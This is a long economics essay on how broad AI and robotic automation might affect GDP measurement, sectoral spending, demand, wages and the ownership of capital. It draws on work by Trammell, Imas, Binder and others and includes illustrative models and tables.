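When growth is chained, a new product can make everyone better off and still leave measured GDP lower than it would have been without it. Trammell considers this more important than any of the gaps in coverage. Suppose an economy makes only food and produces 5 percent more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1 percent a year. As people get enough food, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

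If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall again. The country would then have exactly as much food as if it had never had music, but a lower real GDP, because the measure depends on the route the economy took as well as where it ended up. Trammell and Jones (2026) use the same example in *When GDP Misleads* to show that GDP can be arbitrarily higher in the world without quartets.

Trammell (2025) applies this to an example of full automation. At first the economy makes one good, and its output grows by 2 percent a year. Then a new technology automates all production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30 percent a year, compounded continuously. People already have enough of the old good, so all the extra output is the new one. By the end, total output is 67 times its original level, and the old good accounts for 1/67 of spending.

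After that, output of the old good grows by 100 percent a year and output of the new good stops growing. GDP growth falls to 100/67, or about 1.5 percent a year. If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would grow by 100 percent a year, but people would be much worse off.

The slowdown resembles cost disease, but it doesn't require a task that only people can do, because machines make both goods. It comes only after 14 years of growth at 30 percent or more, so it bears more on how long explosive growth could last than on whether it could happen.

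Trammell's paper "Hyperbolic goods, exponential GDP" goes further and shows that growth might never speed up. In the 2026 version of the model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, each at its own date. Before that date, its output grows faster and faster, but people benefit less and less from more of it and shift their spending to goods that are still scarce. A good that is a hundredth of a year from becoming free grows five times as fast as one that is a tenth of a year away, but receives only a fifth as much spending. The two therefore add the same amount to GDP growth, as does every other good people are buying, so total growth stays constant forever.

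Old books work somewhat like this. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. Two other models show how a steady supply of new goods can produce steady growth. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2025), a constant number of new goods arrives in each period, and GDP grows stably without exponential growth in quantity, quality or variety. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* attributes most growth to goods in mid-life, which already make up a noticeable share of spending and are still expanding.

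These models show what is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. New goods might well grow faster than old ones, as semiconductors did. Trammell gives two reasons to expect them to grow more slowly: a wider range of goods spreads research more thinly, and producers of a new good have had less practice making it. The first reason would matter less if AI made research abundant.

Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's 2025 post, objected that the slowdown comes almost entirely from assumptions about what people want. If the second good had always been possible to make, people would eventually have moved their spending to it, with or without automation. Riedel therefore saw little reason to expect AI to change the pattern, and predicted rapid GDP growth as long as some people had projects with no natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies. Trammell replied that the same technology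 could automate production and create the new goods, so the two might well arrive together. But he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed automation's direct effect, and thought they could also add to it.

His own forecast is very wide. If machines can do everything, Trammell's middle range for peak growth runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. He also gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, will permanently hold growth to at most ten times today's rate. Combining the two gives

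1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

So he sees an even chance that growth never rises above about ten times its current rate, which puts his median at about the 30 percent threshold. The forecast depends partly on how GDP is measured. He notes that a ban on renting out beaches and artefacts would remove them from GDP and could let measured growth explode, while making people worse off.

### Counting energy, tonnes and robots instead

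Binder avoids these problems by leaving prices out. He argues that military power, human employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, regardless of price. This argument is convincing for a government worried about a rival's arms production, because a rival whose steel and drone output doubled every year would be dangerous even if falling prices kept its GDP growth at 3 percent.

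But physical quantities have to be combined too, and in Binder's simulation of the build-up they grow at very different speeds. *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, which presents the simulation, concludes that there is no single moment at which "the economy" doubles. Energy grows more slowly than the number of robots and is probably a fairer measure, because robots start from almost nothing and could multiply a hundredfold before the rest of industry changed much.

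Energy use does not reflect all gains in efficiency or quality. If chips did twice as much work per unit of electricity, a country could quadruple its computing while only doubling the power it supplied to data centres. A better medicine might need no more energy to make than the one it replaced. Tonnage and robot counts have a similar weakness, because a tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of chips, and a clumsy robot counts the same as a skilled one.

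Physical totals are also a poor guide to living standards. Between 1913 and 1955, Soviet output of machinery and equipment, including weapons, rose 58-fold, while output of consumer goods such as shoes and clothing only tripled, growing less than 3 percent a year.

Trammell suggests choosing a measure to suit the question. Energy use shows how fast a civilisation is using up its available resources. Real GDP may be a reasonable guide to how fast life seems to be changing, if people's spending roughly follows their attention. For welfare, Trammell and Jones propose a measure based on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. People pay more when they have more to live for, so the measure can include the benefits of new goods and free services. By this measure, the value of an American's remaining life has risen an estimated five- to sevenfold since 1940, compared with about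 twofold by the usual method. The result is fragile, because changing the assumed interest rate by one percentage point changes estimated annual welfare growth by the same amount.

Another measure could detect a machine sector while it was still too small to affect GDP. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows output, energy use and electricity generation, and also estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to the owners of capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. If the figure for electronics approached 100 percent, almost none of the money would be paying for human work. Even if electronics made up only 1 percent of GDP, that would be a sign that the industry could expand without more workers.

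## What broad automation would do to shops, restaurants, care and housing

If restaurants grew by 30 percent a year for ten years just by serving more meals, someone who now eats out three times a week would then eat out 41 times a week, or about six times a day. People eat roughly 21 meals a week, so eating every meal out would increase this person's restaurant meals only sevenfold. The average meal would have to become twice as good to make up the rest, and statisticians would have to count the improvement as extra output instead of a higher price.

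Productivity can also rise without extra output. If robots let a restaurant serve the same meals with a tenth of the staff, the gain is the other workers' freed time, which adds to GDP only if they use it to produce something else.

### How prices, incomes and scarcity set a sector's size

People buy more of a good when it gets cheaper, and more of most goods when they get richer. The price elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The income elasticity, μ, is the percentage by which they rise when income rises by 1 percent. If both stay constant, then relative to today

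quantity = price^(−ε) × income^μ

spending share = price^(1−ε) × income^(μ−1)

where the price is relative to other goods and income is adjusted for inflation. The table applies these formulas to a tenfold rise in income, which takes about nine years at 30 percent growth. The elasticities are made up, and the last three columns show multiples of today's level.

| Type of good | ε | μ | Price | Quantity | Spending share |
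|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A want that people soon satisfy, such as basic food | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| A want that keeps growing, such as better medicine | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 158 | 1.6 |
| Something in fixed supply, such as beachfront land | 1 | 1.2 | 16 | 1 | 1.6 |

Food output rises two and a half times, but food's share of spending falls to a fortieth of its original level. The price of beachfront land rises until demand equals the available supply. Anything in fixed supply takes a growing share of spending whenever μ is larger than ε.

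Nobody knows these elasticities for most services. In the interview with Patel, Imas said economists lack data on how demand would respond, and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it. The elasticities would also change as incomes rose, because people's time is limited. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that faster technology doesn't speed up people, their conversations or their learning. A household with ten times the income still has only seven evenings a week for restaurants, concerts and friends.

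### The precedent of farming

Farming is the best-documented case of machines taking over most of the work in a large sector. The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent today. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, farm output roughly tripled between 1948 and 2023. Farms used 76 percent less labour and 28 percent less land, but about twice as much fertiliser, energy and other purchased supplies.

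Western Livestock Journal's *US labor productivity per hours worked has grown* (2022) reports that US farm output per worker rose about sixteenfold between 1948 and 2017. If farms had kept all their workers and found enough land and customers, they could have produced 16 times as much food. Instead, they produced three times as much, and working hours fell by more than 80 percent. The US population more than doubled over the period, so output per American rose much less than total output.

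Food became cheap as farm prices rose at less than half the rate of prices in general between 1948 and 2004, according to Kassel, MacDonald and Wang (2008), *Productivity Growth Drives Expanded Agricultural Production*. Food's share of household income fell from 16.8 percent in 1960 to 9.9 percent in 2000 and then stayed almost flat, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Average share of income spent on total food in the United States*.

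The whole fall in food's share of income came from groceries. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, groceries fell from 14.1 to 5.5 percent of Americans' income between 1960 and 2007, while eating out rose from 3.4 to 4.1 percent. Its newer figures for 2025 are 4.8 percent for groceries and 4.9 percent for eating out. Once ingredients were cheap, people spent more of their food budget on having someone else cook and serve them.

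Even this very successful automation never made farm output grow quickly. In the fastest of the 12 periods in the USDA Economic Research Service's figures, 1957 to 1960, output grew by 4.1 percent a year. AI could automate a sector much faster than tractors did, but how much of the gain became extra output would still depend on demand. The comparison is less reassuring about jobs, because factories and offices needed the people who left farming, while machines might also do the work that people displaced by AI would move to.

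### Five sectors after automation

If capable robots became cheap, the history of farming suggests roughly the following changes over the next decade or two. These are guesses about rich countries, and they assume that most households can still afford what the robots make.

| Sector | Output | Relative prices | Spending share | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | Several times as many goods | Fall | Falls | Far fewer |
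| Restaurants | More meals, and better ones | Fall for robot-made meals, rise for human service | Roughly steady | Fewer cooks, perhaps more hosts |
| Health and care | Much better treatment, somewhat more human attention | Fall for treatment, rise for human care | Rises | Fewer clerks, more carers |
| Education | Better teaching in about the same hours | Fall for tutoring, rise for human teaching | Uncertain | Depends on class sizes |
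| Housing | Larger and better homes, few of them in the most popular places | Fall for buildings, rise for land | Steady or rising | Far fewer builders |

#### Shops

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate that machines do only about half of the tasks in retail, compared with 81 percent across private business. But from 1987 to 2017, the productivity of the machines that shops use grew at least 8.5 percentage points a year faster than that of shop workers. This gap ranges from 6.5 to 12.1 points as σ goes from 0.1 to 0.5, and drops to 2.2 if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

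Retail productivity grew by only 1.7 percent a year despite a gap of 8.5 points, because machines received 20 percent of the sector's income and workers 80 percent, and a fifth of 8.5 is 1.7. On farms the gap was 3.2 points, but machines and other capital received 57 percent of income, so the contribution to growth was about the same. By the weak-link formula, with σ at 0.3, even infinitely productive tills, scanners and stock software would raise retail output by only about 10 percent.

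Faster growth therefore depends on machines taking over the half of tasks that people still do, including filling shelves, handling returns and advising customers. Over those 30 years, machines took over an average of 1.6 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, it would take more than 40 years to halve what is left. General-purpose robots could make this much faster, because a robot that fills shelves at night doesn't require shoppers to change their habits.

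Online shopping does require that, and it has spread slowly. Vontobel's *What we don’t know* (2026), an investment firm's commentary, puts it at about 15 percent of US retail sales after 30 years. This is some evidence that many people like visiting shops, or at least that they change their habits slowly when the alternative is only somewhat more convenient.

If goods and delivery became nearly free, the next limit on what people bought would be space at home. A family might want three times as many clothes and appliances, or much better ones, but would run out of room long before it had 14 times as many. As with groceries, people would then probably buy more goods but spend a smaller share of their income on them. Most of the shops that kept their staff would be those where customers came for advice or company.

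#### Restaurants

Machines could take over cooking, washing up, ordering and delivery. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses Starbucks to argue that customers might not want this. The chain spent years automating its coffee-making and cutting staff, then decided this had been a mistake. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. Starbucks is now hiring more baristas per shop and reversing some of the automation.

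The Starbucks case shows that service matters even for a standard product, but it is weaker evidence that the service must be human. Starbucks compared well-staffed shops with understaffed ones and did not test baristas against equally capable robots. People who only want coffee can also make it at home for much less, so Starbucks customers may care more about the surroundings than most consumers do.

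Inflation-adjusted spending on eating out grew from $818 billion in 1997 to $1.41 trillion in 2025, or 1.9 percent a year, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. It now makes up 56 percent of all food spending. Higher incomes would probably increase it further, but appetite and the number of tables on popular streets limit the number of meals. Landlords there could also raise rents and take part of the gain.

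Robots would probably split the restaurant business in two. Robot kitchens could sell excellent meals for little more than the cost of the ingredients, while restaurants with human hosts charged much more for an evening out. Those restaurants would have to offer something besides good food. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell points out that eating a human-cooked dish leaves less appetite for a healthier and better-tasting robot-cooked one.

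#### Health and personal care

Doctors spend much of their time on work away from patients. In the interview with Patel, Imas mentions insurance forms and calls to drug companies, and says that talking to patients isn't the main part of the job. If a doctor spent a third of the week with patients and AI took over everything else, the same doctor could see three times as many patients, or spend three times as long with each current patient.

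The supply of human attention is hard to expand. If everyone wanted two hours a day of one-to-one attention from a carer, therapist or trainer, a quarter of the population would have to provide it, working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Such services could perhaps grow several-fold, but they could not keep growing 14-fold every decade, the rate that 30 percent annual growth implies.

Treatment could improve much more, because machines can invent drugs, read scans and perform operations. Trammell includes extra years of life among the things some people might never have enough of. Spending on medicine could therefore keep rising even as existing treatments got cheaper, as in the second row of the elasticity table. Trials would still limit the pace of progress, because patients' bodies can take years to respond.

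Robots might take over lifting, washing and night-time monitoring in care homes before people trusted them to comfort a frightened resident. Relatives would then pay mainly for staff to provide that comfort. Staff could spend far more time on it, so care might improve a lot even if homes housed no more people and statisticians recorded hardly any growth.

Governments pay for much of this work, and for most schools. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which automation makes public services more expensive relative to private goods. If private goods are a poor substitute for those services, public spending suffers from cost disease, taking up a larger share of consumption as the relative cost rises. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, a doubling of the relative cost would raise the public share of consumption from 20 to 26 percent. The relative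 cost would not rise if robots lowered costs in hospitals and schools as quickly as in private industry.

#### Education

AI can already explain material, set exercises and mark them. But pupils still have to learn the material themselves, and a school can't fit 14 times as many lessons into a week. Growth in education would have to come from pupils learning more per hour or learning new things. Most of this growth might not appear in GDP. If statisticians measured a school's output by its number of pupils, an AI tutor that doubled what each pupil learned would not raise the school's measured output.

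Schools look after children as well as teach them, and that care is harder to automate than the teaching. Running a kindergarten class is one of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades. The number of jobs would depend on what parents wanted and what taxpayers would fund. Cutting classes from 25 children to five would take five times as many teachers, so education could absorb a large number of displaced workers.

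Some spending on education is competitive. In the Forethought essay, Trammell discusses goods whose value depends on having more than one's rivals, such as weapons, lawyers and marketing. Private tutoring for admission to a famous university works the same way. If every applicant had an excellent AI tutor, the number of places would stay the same, and parents might spend even more on any remaining advantage.

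#### Housing

The early rise in building costs that Binder expects would probably make new homes more expensive before they got cheaper.

Once construction became cheap, how much buyers saved would depend on the supply of land. Suppose a house sells for $400,000, half for the building and half for the plot. If robots cut the building cost by 80 percent, it would fall to $40,000. With plenty of plots available, the price of the house would fall to $240,000. But if the number of plots were fixed and buyers could still afford $400,000, they would bid the price of the plot up to $360,000, and the landowner would receive the entire saving.

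Real cities fall between these extremes. Taller buildings put more homes on each plot where planning rules allow them. Self-driving cars would make long journeys less tiring, although roads could still get congested. Full automation would also remove a main reason people pay so much to live in London or San Francisco, since people without jobs don't need to live near an office, though they might still pay a lot to live near friends or the sea.

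The farming precedent is only partly encouraging for housing. American farms tripled output on less land because one field can replace another, but a home buyer who wants to live near family can't substitute a cheap plot 500 miles away.

Housing would also respond slowly because most homes already exist. If builders added 1 percent to the housing stock in the first year and doubled their output every year after that, the stock would be only 15 percent larger after four years and would reach twice its original size during the seventh. To match ten years of 30 percent growth through size alone, a family with a 100-square-metre home would need one of nearly 1,400 square metres. Most families would probably prefer a moderately larger home in a better location, but construction robots can't supply better locations.

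### Whether spending would shift to human services

Imas expects automation to move spending towards the relational sector, where buyers value a product partly because a person provided it. The sector includes nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters as well as artists and musicians. As machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people have more money left, and he expects them to spend it on attention, status and things that others can't have. He claims that workers' share of national income would remain substantial, though not necessarily as large as it is now. He limits the argument to rich countries, since poorer ones that depend on exporting ordinary goods might lose their main source of income.

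Past spending patterns give the argument some support. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, whom Imas cites, attribute over 75 percent of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

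Trammell shows in the Forethought essay that even a mild taste for human services could come to dominate spending. He measures people's satisfaction as

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of human services. However much people consume, machine-made goods can never provide more than 10 units of satisfaction, and human services never more than 1. The table keeps human services fixed at 1. It assumes that prices reflect how much people want a little more of each, and that machine output grows by 30 percent a year.

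| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services | Growth of total consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 26% |
| 5 | 52% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% |

Machine output grows from the level in the top row to the level in the bottom row in less than nine years. By then people have so many machine-made goods that doubling them again would add almost no value, and measured growth has nearly stopped even though machine output is still growing by 30 percent a year.

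Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the example leaves out new goods. Mongolians went on to buy cars and smartphones, though an economist there in the year 1000 could have predicted that they would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Coca-Cola, like a singer, has a unique identity, but its original drink's share of US soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to under a fifth today as companies invented alternatives. Using human services would also take time. Trammell expects that nearly everyone will eventually prefer driverless taxis, and thinks those people would refuse a human driver even if the ride were free.

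Trammell and Imas also disagree about what the spending of today's rich shows. Imas points to billionaires who buy handmade clothes and handpicked food. In a comment on the essay, Trammell replies that the rich have been buying more of such things than the poor do since the Dark Ages. He adds that society has since become hundreds of times richer but still spends almost nothing on human performers, mostly because people invented other things to buy. Imas answers that performers are a small part of what he means, and that today's rich already choose from a huge range of mass-produced goods.

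Imas is right that performers are too narrow a test. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of US GDP, while he counts nearly 50 million American workers in care, education, hospitality and similar services. But his count includes both workers whose jobs machines can't yet do and workers whom customers would still choose over a good robot. Nobody knows how large the second group is. We can't tell from what rich people buy today, because even a billionaire can't yet hire a robot nurse as capable as a human one.

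There is little direct evidence on how much buyers will pay for human work. In an experiment with art prints, Imas and Graelin Mandel found that people bid 44 percent more for a human-made print when it was the only copy, compared with 21 percent more for an AI-made print. In earlier experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that randomly chosen people could not have it.

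These results measure the value of exclusivity, not the value of a human nurse or teacher. They also suggest that some relational spending can't add much to growth, because not everyone can own what others lack. As people got richer, they could bid up the price of unique paintings, but the number per buyer would hardly change. The size of the relational sector after automation is mostly a guess until someone collects the data needed to estimate it, which Imas told Patel would come from asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a person doing each task.

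### Three ways the growth could be distributed

The table compares three possible economies, using made-up numbers. Each cell shows the share of total spending, then yearly growth.

| | Even growth | Machine boom | Cheap goods, costly services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and factories | 15%, growing 30% | 30%, growing 100% | 15%, growing 30% |
| Automated consumer goods and services | 45%, growing 30% | 30%, growing 2% | 25%, growing 30% |
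| Human services and scarce land | 40%, growing 30% | 40%, growing 2% | 60%, growing 1% |
| GDP growth | 30% | 31% | 13% |

Growth at the same rate in every sector is the most demanding scenario. Robots would have to work well in kitchens, wards and classrooms, and customers would have to accept them there. Each sector would need enough new or improved products to make its output worth 14 times as much after a decade, and statisticians would have to record the improvement. Builders would have to overcome the shortage of good locations. The history of farming gives no reason to expect sectors with such different limits to grow at the same rate.

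Rapid growth in ordinary sectors is more plausible in poor countries, where people still want more ordinary goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At 30 percent growth a year, output would rise tenfold in about nine years. Much of the increase could be in the kinds of homes, meals, vehicles and medicines that already exist, but someone would have to supply them to people who can't afford them now.

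A machine boom can happen without robots in restaurants, as long as investors or governments keep buying enough machines as the price falls to hold them near 30 percent of spending. Such spending fits the early years of Binder's build-out, when robots are scarce and factories outbid households for them. It would be harder to sustain for decades, because the owners would presumably want to use the factories to make something for people eventually, unless they were competing for military power or for wealth itself.

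Goods could become cheap and human services expensive if consumers could afford the output, if they either preferred people or had no capable robots to choose instead, and if new machine-made goods arrived too slowly to draw spending back from those services. GDP growth could then fall well below 30 percent while factory output was still growing that fast. If Trammell is right about new goods, more of the spending would stay on machine-made goods, and growth would depend on how quickly machine output rose.

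The machine boom seems the most likely of the three at first, because factories can use rough early robots long before people would want them for childcare. Restaurant meals would become much cheaper only after robot makers had met enough of the factories' demand to start selling to kitchens.

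## Who would buy the output and who would own the machines

Robot kitchens and automated shops would need customers with money, and most people get it by working. Martin Ford (2009), in *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong about economic growth*, predicted that automation would eventually leave too few people with spare income to support mass production. He didn't expect cheaper goods to solve this, because many low-paid workers would struggle to pay for housing and health care even if everything at Walmart were free. Suppose a family spends 40 percent of its income on goods that become free and 60 percent on rent and care. If its income halves, it can no longer afford the same rent and care.

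The Christian Science Monitor's *Humans need not apply* describes Ford's nightmare scenario, in which machines leave three-quarters of American workers unemployed by 2089. In it, even people who still have jobs spend less because they expect to lose them.

### How falling wages could shrink the economy

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* illustrates the argument with an imaginary island of 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers gather fish and coconuts using the owners' nets and ladders, and spend all their wages on those foods. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When nets that need no workers take over the fishing, the workers move to coconuts, and cheaper fish may leave them better off. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers have no wages to spend. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

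The displaced workers could still catch fish for one another by hand, unless the owners kept them off the beach and out of the groves. So the parable depends on who controls the land as well as who earns wages.

Imas then puts numbers on a whole economy. People spend a baseline amount plus part of each extra dollar they receive, 90 cents for workers and 20 cents for owners. If firms produce only what people buy,

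output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average spending from an extra dollar)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 5% |
| Average spending from an extra dollar | 62 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Baseline spending | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Output nearly halves even though prices have fallen by 30 percent. With these numbers, output would start to shrink once workers' share fell below 57 percent. At 45 percent, the share in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, output would be 18 percent lower, whereas GDP in the institute's model is about a third higher. One large difference is that Imas's first calculation leaves out investment.

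In his second version, owners save so much that investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output at 100. Interest rates would have to fall to encourage that much investment, but they can't fall far below zero, and firms that expect weak sales may not want to borrow anyway. So investment drops, the capital stock shrinks and output settles at about 37.

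Imas considers investing 50 percent of output unrealistic unless profitable projects become much more common. But full automation could make them more common, and the explosive growth models rely on high investment. Imas's example has a capital-output ratio of 3 and implies depreciation of 5 percent a year. With those figures, if machines could replace workers, investing half of output would give growth of 50/3 − 5, or about 12 percent a year. The same savings could therefore produce a slump or a boom, depending on whether investors found enough profitable projects.

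### Why firms might automate too much

Competing firms have little reason to protect their customers' incomes. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry in which every firm knows that layoffs reduce spending. With their illustrative values, replacing a worker who earns $100 saves $70, before the cost of fitting the AI into the business, and lowers the industry's revenue by $35. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that lays off the worker loses only $3.50 of that revenue, so it keeps automating until fitting in one more AI costs $66.50. The ten firms together would earn the most if each stopped at $35, so they automate almost twice as much as is good for their own profits.

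In this model, a universal basic income supports spending but doesn't change firms' decisions to replace workers, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. Sharing profits with staff would help a little, but no firm would do it voluntarily, since only 5 cents of each shared dollar would come back to it as sales. A tax of $31.50 per replaced worker would make each firm bear the full loss from replacing that worker.

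This is a good argument that competition can push automation too far, but it is weaker evidence that a whole economy would run out of customers. The basic model treats owners' spending outside the industry as lost, although other industries would receive it. If owners spent about half their savings on the industry's own products, its revenue would stop falling. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

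### Where the missing spending could come from

Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because rich people keep finding new things to buy, though weak demand could keep growth towards the low end of current forecasts. In his first calculation, output would stay at 100 if new and cheaper goods doubled baseline spending instead of raising it by 5 percent. His example of a want that people satisfy is artificial light, whose real price fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s without a 40,000-fold increase in use. A reader replied that use per person had still risen about 13,000-fold, which, if correct, makes light a poor example of satisfied demand.

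In Seth Benzell's model, which Imas also discusses, the problem is too little saving. Long-lasting software makes programmers redundant and lowers wages, so young people save less and there is less money to replace worn-out capital. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level, while the capital stock falls by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Since Ford's slump requires too much saving, the two dangers would tend to offset each other.

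Governments could also give everyone some capital income. Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund that owns shares and pays dividends to citizens, as Alaska's does. He would bar people from selling their stakes, because anyone who sold through bad luck or bad judgement might be left with neither wages nor capital.

He argues that such a fund wouldn't discourage investment, whereas a tax on AI companies might. Whether that is true depends on how the fund gets its shares. Alaska had oil revenue, but most governments would have to borrow, raise taxes or demand shares from the companies. Buying early would be much cheaper than waiting until those companies made up most of the economy.

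### Selling machines to machine makers

A machine sector might need no household customers. Ford disagreed in a comment on the forum LessWrong, arguing that everything an economy makes is ultimately for a person. When General Motors buys steel, he wrote, the steel enters GDP only when someone buys the car. That is true of steel, but GDP counts new machines when firms buy them. His stronger point is that firms invest only if they expect someone to want the results.

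The earlier example of steel mills and machine factories shows how the accounts can balance without households. Suppose steel sells for $1,000 a tonne and a machine for $20,000, and each industry starts with 50 machines.

| | Mills | Machine factories |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 500 tonnes for $500,000 | 50 machines for $1,000,000 |
| Steel bought | None | $500,000 |
| Left to spend on machines | $500,000 | $500,000 |
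| New machines bought | 25 | 25 |
| Machines worn out | 5 | 5 |
| Machines at the end of the year | 70 | 70 |

On this von Neumann growth path, the two industries buy everything they make, earn a 40 percent return after depreciation, and can repeat this on a larger scale the next year.

But the accounts balance only while both industries keep expanding. If they only replaced worn-out machines, orders would fall from 50 machines a year to 10, and four-fifths of the factories' machines would stand idle. Investors who feared this might never build the factories. They would need to believe that expansion would continue, or that they could eventually switch the machines to making something people or governments wanted.

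Owners might also lose interest in consuming more as they got richer. In the earlier saving formula, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Patient owners with a 30 percent return would choose growth of only 3 percent if η were 10. Trammell and Korinek show that if the return keeps rising, growth would accelerate at any fixed η. Only an η that keeps rising with consumption could prevent this.

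A few determined investors could keep the process going. If the owners of 1 percent of the machines earned a 40 percent annual return and reinvested all of it, while everyone else only replaced what wore out, the first group would own more than half of all machines after 14 years. The lack of household customers is therefore a better reason to expect a late or hesitant start than to think the process is impossible.

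Consumers could still benefit from such a boom. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still requires people. If capital accounts for 30 percent of the cost of those goods and the number of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by about 8 percent a year and workers keep a constant share of income. This holds only if σ is exactly 1 in consumer industries. If σ were lower, the shortage of workers would hold back consumption, and if it were higher, workers' share of income would fall.

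### Wages when machines can do every job

In most models of full automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages can still rise, because a small share of a huge economy can be worth more than a large share of today's. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors have supplied enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain on average, because each group can concentrate on what it does relatively well.

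Scarce land changes the result because more machines and people on the same land produce less per head. The table applies Trammell and Korinek's formulas to a tenfold rise in output that comes entirely from more or better machines.

| How well machines replace workers | Land and resources' share of income | Wages (today = 1) | Labour share (60% today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfectly (σ = 2) | None | 3.2 | 19% |
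| Imperfectly (σ = 2) | 5% | 3.0 | 18% |
| Perfectly | None | 1.0 | 6% |
| Perfectly | 5% | 0.89 | 5% |
| Perfectly | 20% | 0.56 | 3% |

In the rows with land, total rents also rise tenfold. In the fourth row, that increase would go to landowners while their tenants earned 11 percent less.

Technology can lower wages even when land is plentiful. Suppose 100 workers share 100 machines, and what they produce together is

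output = √(machines × workers)

Suppose workers and their machines produce 100 units a year, half of which goes to wages, and one more machine would add half a unit. Then someone invents a robot that costs the same as a machine and makes a whole unit a year by itself. As the workers' machines wear out, owners buy robots instead, until the workers have only 25 machines left and one more would also add a whole unit.

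| | Before robots | After robots |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used by workers | 100 | 25 |
| Robots | 0 | 950 |
| Output of workers and their machines | 100 | 50 |
| Output of robots | 0 | 950 |
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total wages | 50 | 25 |
| Labour share | 50% | 2.5% |

In this example, output has risen tenfold, but total wages have halved because workers have a quarter of the equipment they used to have. Wages would recover only if the technology that workers use improved faster than robots did.

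Wages could also rise for years before falling, a pattern that Trammell and Korinek report in a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. While people still do some essential tasks, plentiful machines make those tasks more valuable, as happens with the work of electricians and cooks in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Once automation outpaces the supply of machines, people and machines compete for the same tasks, and wages drop. Rising pay for electricians in the early 2030s would therefore be weak evidence that their wages would stay high.

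These cases leave out any preference for human services, which could keep both wages and the labour share high.

### The same growth with different owners

The robot example can also show how much ownership matters. Suppose nine-tenths of households at first live on wages totaling 50 units and spend all of them. After the robots arrive, capital earns 975 units a year, and its owners reinvest half.

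| Arrangement after the robots arrive | Wage-earning households' spending | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Wages only | 25 | 0.5 times |
| Wages plus transfers worth 5% of output | 75 | 1.5 times |
| Wages plus dividends from a public fund that owns a fifth of capital | 122.5 | 2.5 times |
| Wages plus an equal share of capital for every household | 464 | 9.3 times |

Total output is 1,000 in every row. If most families had only their wages, they would have to cut back on restaurant meals and care even as factory output grew rapidly. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, they could afford nearly everything robots could make. Transfers equal to 2.5 percent of output would return spending to its old level, so preventing hardship would cost little compared with the gains, if governments could collect the money.

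A public fund would have to limit its payouts to maintain its share of the capital stock. If it owned a fifth of the stock and distributed all its earnings while the total grew by 30 percent a year, its share would fall to less than 2 percent in ten years.

Private ownership could become more concentrated for the same reason. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) takes up the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that rich people's capital grows faster, partly because they save more and mainly because large fortunes earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Such differences would matter much more if nearly all income came from capital. If two fortunes start equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 25 percent, the first will be about seven times as large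 after 50 years.

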